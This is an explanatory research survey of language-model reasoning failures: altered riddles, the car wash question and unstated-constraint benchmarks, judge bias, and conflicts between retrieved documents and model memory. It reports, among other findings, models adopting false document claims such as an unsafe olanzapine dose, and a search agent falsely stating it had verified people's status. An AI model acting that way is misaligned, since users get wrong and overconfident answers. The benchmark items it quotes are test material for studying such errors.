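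The same study is evidence that recitation does not explain every such error. How often a policy study had been cited did not predict whether models answered correctly. One question was based on a widely cited experiment in which daycare centres fined parents for collecting their children late, and more parents then came late. The models answered it correctly only 39% of the time. With the riddles, specific text misled the models, but here a general expectation that fines deter people seems to have outweighed a specific result that was probably in the training data.

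Results from 2026 are mixed on whether reasoning before answering helps. In one category of *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common-sense trick questions, turning on thinking mode raised one model's accuracy by 13.3 points and lowered another's by 20. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared famous probability puzzles with reworded versions, and the models that answered without written reasoning did worst.

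That study also included an altered version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. In the altered version the contestant should not switch, but several models still answered "switch". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models than those in any of these tests.

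### The Einstellung effect in people

People fail in a similar way, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, someone can measure 100 units by filling the 127-unit jar, then pouring from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice (127 − 21 − 2 × 3). After five practice problems with this solution, participants had to measure 18 units with jars of 15, 39 and 3. Most used the same method (39 − 15 − 2 × 3), although 15 + 3 is simpler. Nearly everyone in a group without the practice problems found the simple solution.

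In errors of this kind, the familiar method is clumsy but correct. One example is an answer about a horse named Sunday when the riddle says the cowboy leaves on Monday. Such answers made up only about 5% of the models' responses. Far more often, the trick did not solve the altered riddle.

Luchins also included an "extinction problem", which the practised method could not solve. Sheridan and Reingold (2013) recount in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* that many participants declared it impossible, although people without the practice solved it easily. This problem is closer to the altered riddles because the old solution no longer works. But the participants noticed that their method had failed, whereas the models gave an answer that didn't fit the question.

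Expert chess players are also better at rejecting a familiar solution when it is bad. Sheridan and Reingold gave 17 experts a position with a familiar move that was good but not the best, and 8 of them chose it. In three other positions, the familiar move was a blunder, and no expert chose it. Scientific American's *How Psychologists Study the Einstellung Effect in Chess* describes players who saw a familiar way to reach checkmate and missed a quicker one, but found it when the researchers moved one bishop to make the familiar solution impossible. Changing Friday to Monday in the cowboy riddle similarly rules out the familiar solution, but most of the models often kept looking for a trick.

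The causes may also differ between people and models. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tracked the eye movements of chess experts for *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008). The players said they were searching for a better solution, but they kept looking at the squares relevant to the one they had already found. None of the riddle studies measured anything comparable inside a model.

Researchers have also applied the term to other kinds of AI error. Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort 16 words into four groups despite misleading connections. GPT-4 solved 6 of 494 puzzles, while the contestants solved 285. It solved 59 after the researchers swapped groups between puzzles, which removed many of the misleading connections. These connections are part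 of the puzzle, so this failure differs from repeating a memorised solution. *MedEinst* (2026) uses the term for models that keep to a typical diagnosis despite contrary details in the patient's case, and reports no meaningful link between a model's size and its resistance to this error.

The clearest difference is that Luchins could establish the cause by comparing people who had done the practice problems with people who had not. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) came closest to this design by putting worked examples in the prompts of three models, but the examples improved the models' performance. For riddles, the equivalent experiment would be to train two copies of a model, one with the original riddle and one without it, and give both the altered version. The recitation check substitutes for this by comparing riddles that the models happen to recite well with riddles they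 recite less well.

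## The car wash question and other unstated constraints

Altered riddles mislead a model because they resemble a text it has probably memorised. An everyday request with no famous original can also mislead it if the usual answer overlooks something too obvious to mention. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all told him to walk, which would leave the car at home.

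An unstated constraint is a fact that decides the answer although the question doesn't mention it. In the car wash question, the constraint is that the car has to be at the car wash. The prior that people walk 50 metres is right for most errands, but the errand here is washing a car, which is evidence against walking.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Felix Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to them. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first try, 11 correctly chose "drive". He then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 were never right. In total, 106 of the 530 answers (20%) were correct. The five reliable models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, but also the small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

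The reason given in most of the wrong answers was that a short walk saves fuel. Some of the right answers had equally poor reasons. The first answer from Perplexity's Sonar was "drive", on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the next ten runs, its answer was "walk" every time, with the same argument.

Another company, Rapidata, put the same question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". That is far above the models' 20%, although seven models scored higher. Careless clicking can't easily explain the human errors. Half of all random clicks would land on "drive", so 57% of the participants would have had to click at random. Some people probably based their answer on the distance, as the models did.

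### How the answer changes with distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested how much the constraint affects the answer. They gave seven open models the car wash question at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about walking or driving to a coffee shop at the same distances, where nobody needs to bring a car. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible answers:

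score = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

A positive score favours walking. If the constraint settled the matter, the car wash score would be negative at every distance. Instead, it fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee shop score, only from a lower starting point:

car wash score ≈ coffee shop score + shift

The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the average shift from −2.0 to −10.1. In Qwen3-32B the average shift was −2.9, which divides the odds of "walk" by about 18. The constraint shifts the decision towards driving, but over short distances the prior preference for walking is stronger. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B favoured walking by about 4,400 to 1 for the coffee shop and about 130 to 1 for the car wash. It first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash.

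The shift is less constant than the correlations suggest, because two curves can rise and fall together while the gap between them changes. In Qwen3-8B the gap was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9, so the constraint also made that model somewhat less sensitive to distance. Still, no model had the flat curve that would mean distance had stopped mattering. The team found the same pattern with a petrol station and a tyre shop. (In the tyre question the car has a flat tyre, so "drive" isn't clearly the right answer.)

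Six of the seven models favoured walking in every wording of the car wash question. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all of them, but its score also fell with distance. Its preference for walking was weak even when the coffee was 10 metres away (0.9), so a small shift was enough to change its answer to "drive". In a test with only the car wash question, it would have appeared to recognise the constraint.

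These scores measure which answer a model favors before it writes anything, which can differ from the answer a user would get. When Wunderlich had GPT-OSS-120B answer and give a reason, it chose "drive" in only one of ten runs.

### Which constraints models miss

Li and colleagues also built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to cover more kinds of constraint. It includes 142 questions in which a tempting answer, such as the nearest or cheapest option, fails for an unstated reason. For example, a service may be unavailable, a shop may be closed, or a sofa may be too heavy to carry on foot. Fourteen models gave free-form answers, which were correct 84.2% of the time on average.

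The models did worst on questions where an object had to be present at the destination, like the car at the car wash. They averaged 61.5% on these questions and 82 to 93% on the other four kinds. Qwen3.5-27B got 78.3% of these questions right, though it had favoured walking in every wording of the car wash question when it had to answer without writing anything first. *BrainBench* has five questions of this kind, including one about whether to walk or sail to a dock that repairs boats. The eight models tested on it averaged 40% on these five.

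The tempting answer may explain part of the difficulty. In HOB, what makes that answer tempting in questions about a missing object is always nearness or speed, never a low price, and nearness misled models the most overall. In 19 scenarios with three versions each, average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the temptation weakened, for example when the car wash was two miles away instead of 50 metres.

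### Pairs that differ by one fact

A model might answer "drive" because it uses the fact that the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to choose the safer option. To tell these apart, a tester can ask whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that uses the constraint should now answer "walk".

HOB has companion questions like this, but they often change much more than the constraint. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, each with two versions that differ by one fact. One pair changes the object from a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp, which is not. Five people judged each version, and the team kept a scenario only if at least four preferred the same action and the changed fact reversed that preference. Ten models then chose between two labelled actions, seven times per version, and a simple program read their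 choices.

Each pair offers a cautious action, which is right when the constraint applies, and an easy action, which is right when it doesn't. Let pA be the share of answers that choose the cautious action when the constraint applies, and pR the share that choose it when the constraint is absent. Selectivity is the difference between them:

S = pA − pR

A perfect model has a selectivity of 1. A model that always chooses the cautious action has a selectivity of 0, since pA and pR are both 1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions, which is pA with the constraint and 1 − pR without it:

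balanced accuracy = (pA + 1 − pR)/2 = (1 + S)/2

A test with only constrained questions reports pA. Subtracting the balanced accuracy shows how far this overstates the model's ability:

pA − (pA + 1 − pR)/2 = (pR − (1 − pA))/2

Here pR is the rate at which the model applies an absent constraint, and 1 − pA is the rate at which it misses a real one. The overstatement is half the difference between these two error rates.

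GPT-5.4 applied 92% of real constraints (pA = 0.92) but also 31% of absent ones (pR = 0.31), which gives a selectivity of 0.61 and a balanced accuracy of 0.805. Its score of 0.92 on the constrained questions therefore overstates its ability, as measured by balanced accuracy, by 0.115. Claude Opus 4.6 had a pA of 1.00 and a pR of 0.18, so its balanced accuracy was 0.91 and the overstatement was 0.09. The human raters had a pA of 0.96 and a pR of 0.10, which gives an overstatement of 0.03.

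The table gives the results for all ten models. The last two columns may differ slightly from these calculations because Li and colleagues used unrounded figures.

| Model | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
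| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first by pA but fourth by balanced accuracy. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. The raters' scores are somewhat inflated because the team chose which scenarios to keep based on how much the raters agreed.

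### Applying constraints that are absent

All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the right action for both versions in 81 of the 100 pairs, and usually chose the cautious action for both in the other 19. This error was about equally common for every kind of constraint, occurring in 19 to 28% of answers.

Balanced accuracy gives both errors the same weight, but their consequences can be very different. Someone who drives to collect a lamp has wasted a little fuel, while someone who walks to the car wash has to go home for the car. A user may therefore reasonably prefer a model that recommends driving when in doubt. But the pairs measure whether the model has checked if the constraint applies, and a cautious answer is not evidence that it has.

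The ten models again missed constraints most often in scenarios where an object must be present, missing 27% of those constraints and at most 8% of any other kind. In these scenarios, GPT-5.4 chose the cautious action in only 47% of its answers and Llama 4 Scout in 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose it. In one scenario, someone wants a shop across the street to put new tyres on a car, and the models said to drive only 46% of the time on average.

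For this kind of constraint, testing only the constrained questions slightly understates a model's ability. The models missed the constraint in 27% of the questions where it was real and applied it in 19% of those where it was absent, so their accuracy on the constrained questions (pA) is about 4 percentage points below their balanced accuracy. These figures come from only 16 scenarios.

#### Using a constraint once it is stated

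Some models could use a constraint they had missed once it was stated. When Li and colleagues added a clause saying, for example, that the couch was far too heavy to carry, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the couch's grey cover, made almost no difference. But the clause about weight supplies the inference the model was supposed to make, so the gain doesn't prove that the model would have made it when asked a neutral question.

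Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked for the constraint inside two open models. A simple classifier could tell from the models' internal numbers whether a question had the constraint, with 94.5% accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. The team then copied internal numbers from a prompt that stated the constraint into a run on one that did not. This pushed Qwen3-14B strongly towards the right answer but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. If the questions with and without the constraint also differed in length and wording, as in HOB, the classifier could have picked up those differences instead, and its accuracy would be weak evidence.

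### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

Jo tried to fix the original failure with better instructions, asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times with each of several prompts. Without instructions, the model never said to drive. When told to describe the situation, task, action and result in order, it was right 17 times. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in those 17 answers, and as getting the person there in the three failures. When told that the car was parked in the driveway but not asked for these steps, it was right only six times. It was right 19 times when given the steps along with details about the user and the car, and all 20 times when also given further background about the situation.

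The gain disappeared in a longer prompt. A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short prompt, the model was right 100 times out of 100. Jo also tested two versions of a prompt of more than 60 lines from an app that coaches people for job interviews. The model was right 0 times out of 20 with one version and 6 times out of 20 with the other. The long prompt asked for the same four steps, but also told the model to lead with specifics. One reply in the app began "Short answer: Walk" and ended by advising the user to drive. Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the four steps, so the perfect score may be due more to the new model than to the prompt.

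*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains on a larger set of 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with numbers that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases. An instruction to check first whether the task is feasible substantially raised the rate in the models tested with it. The starting rates were low partly because the team kept requests that had already made a model fail.

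Neither Jo nor Wu and colleagues asked matching questions without the constraint. A model that always said "drive" would get full marks on Jo's test. Wu and colleagues gave credit for declining only if the model explained why the request was impossible, but their test can't show whether a model would reject possible requests too. A prompt that makes a model more cautious could therefore appear to fix the problem even if it makes the model reject possible requests.

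Li and colleagues tested three such prompts on both versions of the CORE-100 scenarios. One asked the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions for reaching the goal, and the third to break the goal into steps. They gave each prompt to four models, making 12 comparisons. Only one gain in selectivity remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. DeepSeek R1's selectivity rose by 0.041 with the prompt to break the goal into steps.

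Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly worse, because it applied constraints that weren't there 4.9 percentage points more often, while its accuracy on the constrained versions rose by only 0.4 points. A fourth prompt asked models to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 applied absent constraints 31 points more often, but its accuracy with real constraints hardly changed, so a test with only constrained questions would have missed the problem.

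The high starting scores don't fully explain why the prompts helped so little. GPT-5.4 was still missing 8% of the constraints, including more than half of those about an object's presence, and the prompts corrected almost none of these errors.

The answer format may be part of the reason. CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line of the reply, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand has to choose before it can follow the prompt. Jo's long prompt seems to have failed in this way. The one clear gain in CORE-100 came from DeepSeek R1, which reasons before its visible answer. In HOB, where models answered freely, the prompt to list conditions raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts. The share rose from 71.8% to 82.4% with the constraint and from 58.9% to 70.9% without it. However, another model graded HOB's answers, and Li and colleagues caution that the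 two tests differ in several ways. Their result is good evidence that a prompt shouldn't be judged by constrained questions alone, but it is weaker evidence that no prompt can help.

Combining both kinds of question in one score can also be misleading. The same prompt raised Llama 4 Scout's overall HOB score from 51.2% to 57.8%, but the gain came from questions without the constraint. Its score on the constrained questions, which the prompt was meant to improve, fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

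### A judge that knows the constraint

Researchers often use a language model as a judge to grade free-form answers, and they may tell it what each question is meant to test. Li and colleagues found that telling the judge this can ruin the results on questions without the constraint. They had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correct grades they knew. Given only the question, the right answer and the model's reply, it graded all 480 correctly.

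The team then gave the judge a note stating the constraint and the tempting wrong answer, and used the same note for both versions of a scenario. The judge still graded all 360 answers correctly where the constraint applied. Where the constraint was absent, 96 of the 120 answers were right, but the judge marked 95 of those wrong. Its grades would have put accuracy at less than 1% instead of 80%. The judge had applied a constraint that the question no longer contained, which is the error the test was supposed to detect.

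This casts doubt on some results from Li, Krishnan and Padman, who had Qwen3-32B judge all the answers. They report that four thinking models correctly answered at most 22% of the questions without the constraint, and that asking Claude Opus 4.6 to think step by step made it far more likely to apply absent constraints. In a separate study, Li and colleagues gave the same model a similar prompt and read its choices directly, and the rate of applying absent constraints rose by only 1.3 points. A faulty judge could explain this gap, but the two studies also used different questions and answer formats. It therefore remains uncertain how thinking mode affects models' tendency to apply absent constraints.

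### Whether the question is fair

After the car wash question spread, some people blamed its wording. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* quotes one who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The objection has some force because people seldom ask whether to walk or drive unless both would work, so a helpful listener might assume that the car is already at the car wash. In one reply, Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking there and then driving the car through the wash, which fits this reading.

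Most models did not give that reason, though. They wrote about fuel and the short distance, but not about where the car was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, and then chose "walk". A model could answer that it depends on where the car is, but Wunderlich's test didn't allow that answer. Two IBM researchers argue in the article that constant requests for clarification would annoy users. A single sentence that mentions the car would avoid that problem.

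People also get the car wash question wrong, which makes the models' failure less strange, but "walk" is still not a good answer. How often people err also depends on the conditions. CORE-100 used trained, paid raters and scenarios selected for being clear, and the raters chose the cautious action 96% of the time when the constraint applied. Of the people who answered Rapidata's single question, 71.5% got it right. The objection about wording is weaker for CORE-100, because people agreed on the answers and the models still missed many constraints that required an object to be present.

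Chris Hay, one of the IBM researchers, says the models that fail are mostly small or have thinking switched off. Wunderlich's results only partly support this. Grok-4-1 was right in eight of ten runs with reasoning and in none without it, but Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice and Sonar Reasoning Pro never. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks describes a run in which DeepSeek R1 reached "drive" in its reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and answered "walk".

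Marina Danilevsky, the other IBM researcher, says the original question no longer works as a test because models have learned it from the internet. A model may have learned this answer without learning to check what an errand requires. Li and colleagues collected their CORE-100 answers in July 2026, five months after the question spread, and the models still told people to walk to the tyre shop more than half the time.

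## Documents that contradict what a language model remembers

A language model may answer from memory even when a document gives it the deciding fact. To test this, researchers first ask the model a question without a document and record its answer. Then they ask again with a document that contains a different answer, and see which of the two the model gives. The first step shows what the model remembers about that question, so researchers don't have to assume it.

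Many AI products give language models documents that can contradict what the models remember. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for documents related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. The documents are meant to supply facts that the model never learned or that changed after its training.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. Without a document, the model answered 20 mg, but the medical reference they used gives 30 mg. They then gave the model the text from that reference, either unchanged or with the dose altered.

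| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (unchanged) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

The unchanged text corrected GPT-4o's mistake, but the version with 45 mg led it to a more dangerous one. The model rejected the extreme doses of 3 and 300 mg, as a careful reader would. But the size of the discrepancy can't fully explain its answers, because it also rejected 12 mg, which is closer to the remembered 20 mg than 45 mg is.

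### Swapped names and coherent passages

In early experiments, models often ignored the document. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". When they asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

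The team used only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + swapped-in answers)

The ratio leaves out answers that match neither name. A model that gives the original answer 20% of the time, the swapped-in answer 50% and another answer 30% has a ratio of 20/70, or about 29%. The models were versions of T5, an older language model, trained further on questions and passages. Those trained on a general set of questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and those trained on news questions up to 75%.

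Much of this came from memorizing specific training questions. In one model, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers weren't in that set. On training questions, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million weights to at least 50% at 11 billion.

The ratio was also higher in models trained with passages that were less relevant to the questions. If the passage often lacks the answer, a model does better in training by memorising it, but this shortcut fails once the passage changes. Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to the training data, which cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered questions whose answers were not in the training data rose by 7.1 percentage points.

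Later systems read several passages at once. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports 2 to 15% memorisation even after the researchers changed the answer in every passage.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names in a passage made it unconvincing. For example, a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA but then mentions the Washington Monument still points to Washington. ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly resisted such passages. The team then had ChatGPT write coherent false passages from scratch, including one that describes government offices and a royal palace in Néma, the supposed capital of the Kingdom of France. When given two of these passages and none supporting the remembered answer, the models rarely kept that answer, with a memorisation ratio of 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

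The memorization ratio rose sharply when the models also received a passage supporting the remembered answer. With one passage on each side, the ratio was 65.4% for GPT-4 and 43.0% for ChatGPT. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but under Bayes' rule equally strong opposing passages cancel out, so even an unbiased model would fall back on its prior belief. GPT-4's ratio of 50.3% when two passages contradicted its memory and one supported it is better evidence of bias. However, GPT-4 had written the supporting passage itself, so some of this preference may reflect a preference for its own wording.

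The order of the passages also mattered. Llama2-7B, a small open model, had a ratio of 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last. This is an error, because a passage's position doesn't affect whether it is true.

### Two opposite errors

The 2021 experiment scored "Taiwan" as correct and "Germany" as wrong, but a user who wanted to know about the First World War would disagree. A model can ignore a correct document, which is prior override, or make the opposite error and accept a false one. The table uses the olanzapine question, with 30 mg as the correct dose.

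| Remembered dose | Dose in the document | Always following the document | Always following memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mg | 30 mg | Right | Right |
| 30 mg | 45 mg | Wrong (accepts a false document) | Right |
| 20 mg | 30 mg | Right | Wrong (ignores a correct document) |
| 20 mg | 45 mg | Wrong | Wrong |

A model that always trusts its memory over a document won't be misled by false documents, but it will also ignore correct ones that contradict what it remembers. A model that always trusts the document will accept those corrections, but it will also repeat the errors in false documents. If a test used only false documents, a model that never read them would get full marks as long as it remembered the answers.

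A better rule depends on how reliable each source is. Suppose a model remembers some kind of fact correctly 80% of the time, and its documents are right 95% of the time, independently of its memory. The chance that only the memory is right is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the chance that only the document is right is 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19. In a conflict, the document is therefore almost five times as likely to be right. For famous facts that the model remembers correctly 99% of the time, with equally reliable documents, the chances are 0.0495 and 0.0095, so the memory is about five times as likely to be right.

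ClashEval measures both errors on 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. When only the document was right, the six models kept their wrong answer 4 to 7% of the time. When only the memory was right, they adopted the document's false answer far more often, from 31.3% of the time for Claude Opus (the 2024 version) to 62.6% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4o did so 60.8% of the time. Models had changed since 2021, and the more common error was now adopting a false answer from the document. Similarly, in the X-ray test with misleading notes, most of the overturned answers matched the note.

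The overall accuracy score in ClashEval averages the two kinds of conflict, so a model that always followed the same source would score 50%. Llama-3 scored 50.0%, GPT-4o 61.5% and Claude Opus 74.3%.

Wu and colleagues also varied how far the false answer was from the truth. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifted years by up to a century, and changed names slightly, significantly or comically. Models followed the document less often as the false answer became more extreme, and less often when they were more confident in the first answer they gave without it, as measured by the probability of that answer's words. A rise of 10 percentage points in that probability lowered the chance of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the model and subject. The same pattern appears with pictures, where models are more likely to follow the image when its evidence is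 clear and their prior is weak.

The team used these probabilities to choose between the model's answers with and without the document. They ranked the model's confidence in each answer against its usual confidence in the same condition, and kept the answer with the higher rank. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from accepting false documents fell by about two thirds, but errors from ignoring correct ones became about four times as common. Based on these figures, the correction reduces errors only if memory is right in more than roughly a quarter of conflicts. ClashEval contains many more false documents than a normal search would return, so accuracy might not improve in a system with good sources.

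*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites an earlier study of a commercial search engine in which about 70% of retrieved passages lacked the answer. When the passages conflicted with the model's memory, the memory was right 47.4% of the time. The paper argues for using a prior instead of a fixed rule to decide which source to trust. It also reports that its own system, which combines a model's memory with a database of facts, sometimes uses an outdated memory instead of the current entry when a fact has changed.

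### Which source the user wants

A document can make false claims about the world, so some resistance to them is justified, unless the user asks only what the document states. This problem is rare with pictures. If someone asks how many legs the dog in a picture has, the picture is the only right source, and knowledge about dogs is useful only for interpreting an unclear image.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested how much the request matters. Five models answered 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. Each question came with a one-sentence document that confidently gave a wrong answer. In one condition, the model saw only the document and the question. In another, it had already answered earlier in the conversation and was then told that a new source disagreed. For 100 questions, a third prompt told the model to use its own knowledge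 and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often the models adopted the document's wrong answer.

| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

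When the prompt told the five models to use only the document, they followed it every time. This instruction affected the three commercial models far more than anything else in the experiment did. The models' prior knowledge still had some effect. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the false answer for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects but only 71.7% of the best known.

All the documents were false, so the experiment can't show how often the same instruction would make a model reject a correct document. Without a document, the models were also right less often than the table might suggest, only 40 to 62% of the time, and many of the answers they abandoned were already wrong.

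*Task Matters* (2026) shows that adding an explanation to a document or repeating its claim made open models rely on the document more. This improved performance on tasks that needed only the document but reduced it on tasks where the model needed its own knowledge.

### Search agents that do not check

A search agent is a model that can look things up on the web before it answers, so outdated memories should cause it little trouble. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested eight such agents on people who had died or left office between February and June 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs.

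The researchers asked about each event directly and indirectly. After the British computer scientist Tony Hoare died, for example, the direct question was whether he was alive. The indirect question was which veteran British computer scientists could write a new foreword for a book, and an answer that recommended Hoare was wrong. They used an indirect question only if the model had named the person in all three attempts without web access, so a later answer without the name was good evidence that the model had found the news.

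The table gives accuracy for six models, each using its own company's search tools at high reasoning effort. Each model answered its own sample of questions, so small differences between models mean little.

| Model | Deaths, direct | Deaths, indirect | Offices, direct | Offices, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 92.0% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
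| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69.0% | 96.0% | 85.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 64.5% | 91.0% | 74.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0% | 34.5% | 89.6% | 72.2% |

Nearly all the models could find a person's death when asked about it, but several recommended dead people in about a third or more of their answers. Because of how the questions were selected, these rates are higher than a user would normally see. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models.

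To find the cause, the team ran the models with a shared search tool and read their searches. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort level, at least 75% of the errors about deaths occurred because none of the model's searches could have revealed the death. When asked for British artists who draw on an iPad, Qwen3.7-Max searched for David Hockney's iPad landscapes and recommended him, but never checked whether he was still alive. Such a model relies on an outdated prior but doesn't override evidence, because it never obtained any.

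All other causes, including true prior override, therefore account for at most a quarter of the errors about deaths in those 13 combinations. GLM-5.1 retrieved a Sports Illustrated report that the American football player Craig Morton had died, but still proposed him as a strong candidate for a museum's selection panel. Qwen3.7-Max retrieved a Wikipedia sentence that dated Viktor Orbán's second period as Hungary's prime minister from 2010 to 2026, then listed him as the current prime minister. Both models were at high reasoning effort and had answered the direct question correctly.

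Sometimes the page itself was out of date. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched for whether Ed Iskenderian, a maker of racing-car parts, was alive in 2025. It found reports of his 104th birthday, recommended him, and said it had verified everyone's status, but he had died in February 2026. A rule to prefer documents over memory would not by itself have prevented this mistake, because the mistake was trusting the page.

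### Thinking before and after the page arrives

More reasoning helped the search agents mainly because it led them to search. In the seven models that Phukan and colleagues tested with the shared tool at both levels of reasoning effort, accuracy on the indirect questions about deaths rose by 28.1 points on average, and errors made without a relevant search fell by 28.9 points. No other kind of error changed by more than 5 points in any model, so there is little sign that extra reasoning made the models better at using a page that contradicted what they remembered.

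GPT-5.4 improved the most, from 35.5% to 94.5% accuracy, and it searched on 97.5% of the questions at high effort. Claude Opus 4.7 still ran no search on 23% of them. When Claude Opus searched at least twice, it was right 78% of the time, about as often as the other models.

Reasoning can lead a model to ignore evidence it sees afterward. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, had open models reason about a question using one passage, then replaced the passage with a version that supported a different answer. One pair of passages gave different birthplaces for the television host Jimmy Fallon. When a model went straight from its old reasoning to a final answer, it repeated the old conclusion in 65.6 to 87.0% of conflicts.

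The result changed when the researchers sent the same reasoning and the new passage as a separate request, with the passage last. On one set of questions, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, then followed the new passage 78.0% of the time, up from 24.0%. The order of the inputs explained most of the improvement in two of the three models tested both ways. Having a model reason afresh also led to the new answer in most conflicts, but telling it to verify the old reasoning did not.

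These errors are not prior override in the strict sense, because the old conclusion came from an earlier passage and not from training. But a search agent that settles on an answer before it opens a page is in much the same position. The commercial models that had already answered in an earlier turn were also less likely to change their answers, although the new source in that experiment was false.

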